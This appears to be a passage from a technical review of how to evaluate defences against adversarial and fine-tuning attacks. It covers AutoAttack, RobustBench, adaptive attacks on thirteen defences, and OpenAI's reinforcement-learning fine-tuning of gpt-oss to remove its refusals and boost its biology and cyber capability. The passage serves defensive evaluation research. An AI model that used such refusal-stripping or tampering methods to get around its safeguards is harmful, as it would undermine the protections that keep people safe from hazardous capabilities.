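Croce and Hein found that the attack's result depends heavily on its step size, η, and that the best value differs between classifiers. The usual loss can also fail when a classifier is almost certain of its answer, because the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. A developer can cause this by multiplying all the classifier's output scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. Rosati and colleagues' rescaling of attention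 weights is a similar trick against fine-tuning.

AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD that choose η automatically. They start with large steps and halve them if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and then continue from the best image so far. One version keeps the usual loss. The other is based on a ratio of the classifier's scores z:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

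Here z_y is the score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so rescaling the scores no longer works as a defence. The suite also includes FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. Every classifier is tested with the same settings, and an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

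The table gives the percentage of test images that four defended classifiers still labelled correctly under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Defence | Developers' figure | PGD, usual loss | PGD, DLR loss | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 |
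| Replacement training loss | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack each fail badly on at least one of these classifiers. Croce and Hein ran the full suite on 49 models, and for 48 of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than ten points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of one obtained by restarting PGD 180 times. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

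### RobustBench and adaptive attacks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes the leaderboard as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. The maintainers run the suite on submitted models themselves. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation every time they label an image. Such designs often hinder gradient-based attacks without making the classifier much more robust, and the maintainers know of no standard test that works reliably on them.

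The suite can still give misleading results on a model that satisfies these rules. On the k-winners-take-all classifier, Square Attack beat the gradient-based attacks by more than ten points, which is odd because it uses less information. Croce and colleagues therefore reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result.

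The leaderboard also accepts results from outside researchers' adaptive attacks, to stop developers from over-adapting their defences to AutoAttack. It lists both a defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any attack so far. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in the original paper, the two differed by at most 0.06 points. But the stronger attacks on those three defences came from their own developers, who had combined AutoAttack with a similar method, so the small gap is weaker evidence than it would be if outsiders had tried hard to break the defences.

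In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed adaptive attacks against thirteen published defences, chosen to illustrate different ideas. They broke all thirteen with well-known techniques, even though almost all of the developers had tested their defences with adaptive attacks of their own.

Tramèr and colleagues had expected one of the defences to hold because its developers seemed to have done everything right. The defence uses a separate detector for each label and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted label gives it a low score. The developers' attack wasted effort on raising the scores of other detectors. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted only the detector for the predicted label, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

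No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated, and argue informally that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen, and it only partly broke two that they broke completely.

### What carries over to unlearning

An unlearning suite could copy several of these practices. Its fine-tuning attack could adjust its own learning rate, which would help because Chen and colleagues found that the most effective rate differs between methods. The suite's maintainers could run every test themselves and publish the best outside result next to the standard one.

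The warning would also be useful in an unlearning suite, where it could appear whenever a prompt recovers more knowledge than fine-tuning does, since fine-tuning normally recovers more. In Che and colleagues' study, it would have appeared for one of the 65 models with the public prompting attacks and for five with the UK AI Security Institute's private attack. It would require no extra attacks, because the suite already runs both kinds.

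Counting an item as broken if any attack succeeds on it does not carry over, because a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. If a model that knows nothing guesses independently under each of K attacks, the chance that it answers a four-option question correctly at least once is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^K$$

If a suite counts a four-choice question as correct when any attack gets it right, random guessing would score about 68% with four independent attacks and 96% with eleven. Guesses under different attacks are not fully independent, so the inflation would be smaller in practice, but an unlearning suite should still score each attack on the whole test and then take the highest score.

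The most important difference is the limit on the attack. Researchers choose an ε small enough to keep an image's true label the same, so any successful attack means the classifier made an error. No limit on fine-tuning gives a similar guarantee, because a short run can miss knowledge the model still has and a long run can teach it knowledge it had lost.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that problems like this have made attacks and defences harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than they were for images, where progress was already slow. To evaluate a defence against fine-tuning, researchers have to use gradients to optimise the model's weights, which often outnumber the inputs by a thousand to one, and choose many more settings. Unlearning adds further problems because it now usually targets a whole subject instead of particular training examples,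 and the boundary between hazardous and ordinary biology is unclear. Training a reference model without the subject is expensive, and a good adaptive attack needs careful tuning for each case.

They also consider the objection that the field has moved on from toy problems to real security. They answer that researchers who want scientific progress should still pick narrow, formal problems that they can measure properly, as the pixel limit once allowed. A fine-tuning suite with a fixed training budget and held-out facts would be such a problem. Failing it would show that the model had kept some of the knowledge, just as failing within the pixel limit shows that a classifier is not robust. Passing would be only weak evidence that the model could resist an attacker with a larger budget.

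### Private attacks and regular additions

The simplest way to stop developers from training on a suite is to keep part of it secret. Che and colleagues' results suggest this is worthwhile, because the private attack exposed four more exceptions than the public ones. But outsiders cannot check a secret attack for mistakes. Qi and colleagues found the flaws in the RepNoise tests only because they had the original code, and similar flaws in a secret attack could go unnoticed for years.

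The benefit of keeping an attack secret also shrinks as the evaluator reports results. If a developer submits 20 variants, none of them more robust, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The evaluator can limit the number of submissions or report only a pass or a fail, though developers then learn less about what to fix. Secrecy also achieves little if the attack closely resembles the public ones, since training against those would make it less effective too.

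Another option is to keep adding new attacks. RobustBench's maintainers say they will replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beats it on many models for similar compute. Each change means testing the old models again, which requires their weights. At *TamperBench*'s scale of 21 models and 40 settings per attack, one new attack would take 840 runs.

New attacks also reach a suite late. This does little harm on a leaderboard, where the maintainers can correct old scores. But if a developer has published a model's weights, an attack added a year later may show that the model was vulnerable all along, when nobody can withdraw it. Developers can also train against each new attack, as TAR's developers did with the combined retain-set and forget-set attack, so a suite that adds attacks only in public will lag behind the defences it tests.

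### Searching for new settings on each model

An evaluator can also keep the attacks public but choose their settings separately for each model. Drawing settings at random prevents a developer from training on the exact runs in the test. But a developer who knows the range of settings can draw from it during training too, much as TAR draws from its own set of attacks.

Searching for the strongest settings is better because the search adapts to the model under test. For image classifiers, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) goes further and uses a search to assemble the suite itself from AutoAttack's components.

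The search takes far more compute than a fixed run. It also misses any attack outside the ranges the evaluator allowed, as *TamperBench*'s weak attack on Booster showed.

Automatic tuning can also fail on the models where it matters most. Croce and Hein compared their self-adjusting PGD with six fixed versions, using the same compute. With the usual loss, it beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. It lost mainly on defences that distorted the gradients, where a very large fixed step worked better. TAR also distorts gradients, so an automatically tuned fine-tuning attack could fail in the same way.

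### An open-ended attempt by a second party

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker has to start again with the new version. The paper likens a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data.

Tramèr and colleagues read each defence's paper for possible weaknesses, studied the code, built the simplest attack that might work and revised it after each failure. They also contacted the developers, and all but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked. Qi and colleagues' re-tests of TAR and RepNoise are the closest equivalent for unlearning, though they mostly used ordinary fine-tuning with different settings and found this was enough.

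This remedy has the best record against defences that had passed earlier tests. Its main drawback is the expert time it needs for each new model or new version of a defence. Scores from different teams are hard to compare, because a lower score may only mean that the attacker was better.

Evaluators also have to decide when to stop attacking a defence. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 11% accuracy on the detector defence, partly because doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, and partly because they saw no sign of misleading gradients. These reasons are sensible, but a team that stopped too early could give similar ones, and Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that any such evaluation is empirical.

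### Worst-case fine-tuning by the developer

OpenAI used its own version of this approach before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss with reinforcement learning (training by reward), first to stop it refusing and then to improve its performance in each field.

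Refusals fell to almost zero without much loss of general ability. In biology, the fine-tuned model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused, but it scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own benchmarks. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold. In cybersecurity, training on 264 practice challenges hardly helped, and every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

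This is a much stronger attack than any in the public suites, and the developer can run it before releasing the weights. But few outsiders could repeat it, because it used OpenAI's internal training system and the paper gives only a general description. The developer also has an interest in the result. An outside group, SecureBio, took part in the evaluation and found that the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average.

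In all thirteen of Tramèr and colleagues' cases, the developers' own attacks missed the weaknesses. That precedent applies less directly to gpt-oss, because OpenAI was measuring how capable it could become and had not built a defence against fine-tuning whose weaknesses the attack could miss.

Wallace and colleagues list reasons they may have fallen short of the true maximum. They used little training data, gave the model simple tools, and did not train it on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Their comparison with other open models is also uneven, because they did not fine-tune the others in the same way. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it would in an equal test, which is the safer error for a release decision.

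The study measures the model's total knowledge after fine-tuning, which is what matters for publishing the weights. That total includes whatever the fine-tuning taught, and the training data contained WMDP's biology questions. To also judge unlearning, an evaluator would have to give a reference model the same training, which could double the cost of an already expensive test.

### Minimum test or usable estimate

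One possible conclusion is that a fixed suite can show that unlearning failed but not that it succeeded. If any attack in the suite recovers held-out knowledge, unlearning has not removed it, but a pass doesn't prove removal because the developer may have built a defence that stops exactly those attacks. Tramèr and colleagues come close to this view when they treat tests against existing attacks as a sanity check and urge researchers to concentrate on adaptive ones. Shankar and colleagues similarly conclude that current unlearning benchmarks measure suppression well but cannot certify removal.

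A fixed suite also gives a usable estimate as long as developers have not trained on it. Che and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning with prompting supports this, since most of their models had no training against fine-tuning. Developers can use such an estimate to choose between methods, but a strict test that can only fail models does not help them choose if no current method that preserves utility can pass it.

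Results from image classifiers suggest that a suite can stay adequate even when models are trained against its attacks. The best models on RobustBench's leaderboards use variants of adversarial training with PGD, and the AutoAttack suite includes two versions of PGD. AutoAttack still agreed closely with the best known attacks on the leading models, probably because there is a limit on how much each pixel can change. PGD searches the whole range of allowed changes, so a classifier that learns to resist it has to become robust across that range, and other attacks can do little better.

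Fine-tuning has no such range to cover, and small changes to an attack's settings were enough to defeat TAR. For defences that involve training against tampering, the evidence better supports treating the suite as a minimum test. For other methods the estimate seems reasonable, though its margins are wide because only eight were tested. An evaluator would also need to know which group a model belongs to, and developers may not disclose that they used suite scores to choose among versions.

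### An experiment that would decide

The disagreement is about something researchers could measure. They would train defences against part of a suite and then check whether the remaining attacks still predict the results of private ones:

1. Divide the tampering attacks into a training part and a held-out part, and have a separate team prepare private attacks, including strong multi-turn prompts.
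2. Apply each unlearning method twice, once as usual and once with additional training against the training part.
3. Discard models that have lost too much utility.
4. Run all the attacks on every remaining model, and on a reference model that never had the knowledge.
5. For each group, count how often the private attacks recover more than each part of the suite does, and check whether each part still ranks the models in the same order as the private attacks.

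The comparison between the two groups would decide the question:

| Effect of training against part of the suite | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Both parts predict private attacks as well as before | The suite is a usable estimate even if developers train on it |
| The training part predicts worse, the held-out part as well as before | The suite is a usable estimate if evaluators keep part of it secret |
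| Both parts predict worse | The suite is only a minimum test for defences of this kind |

How the researchers divide the attacks could change the outcome. If they put LoRA fine-tuning in one part and full fine-tuning on the same text in the other, training against one would probably lower the results of both, and they would learn little from the held-out part about unfamiliar attacks. They should also try keeping each family of attacks together, such as all fine-tuning in one part and all pruning and latent-space attacks in the other.

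The number of methods is a harder constraint. By the calculation used earlier for Che and colleagues' eight methods, showing that the suite falls short of private attacks on fewer than 10% of methods would require testing 29 independent methods and finding that it falls short on none. Zloczower and colleagues found fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning to survey. Even if all fifteen could work for unlearning and the suite fell short on none, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. Compute is also a problem, because defences such as TAR simulate attacks throughout their training.

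Weak private attacks would also make the suite look better than it is, since almost any tampering attack would recover more knowledge than they did. The private set should therefore include open-ended attacks on at least a few of the models by experts who know how each defence works.

A first version could train only TAR, several times, leaving out a different family of attacks each time. This would take less compute but would not test other methods. During TAR's development, the added attack lost far more than the others, and these runs would show whether that result was typical or depended on that particular attack.
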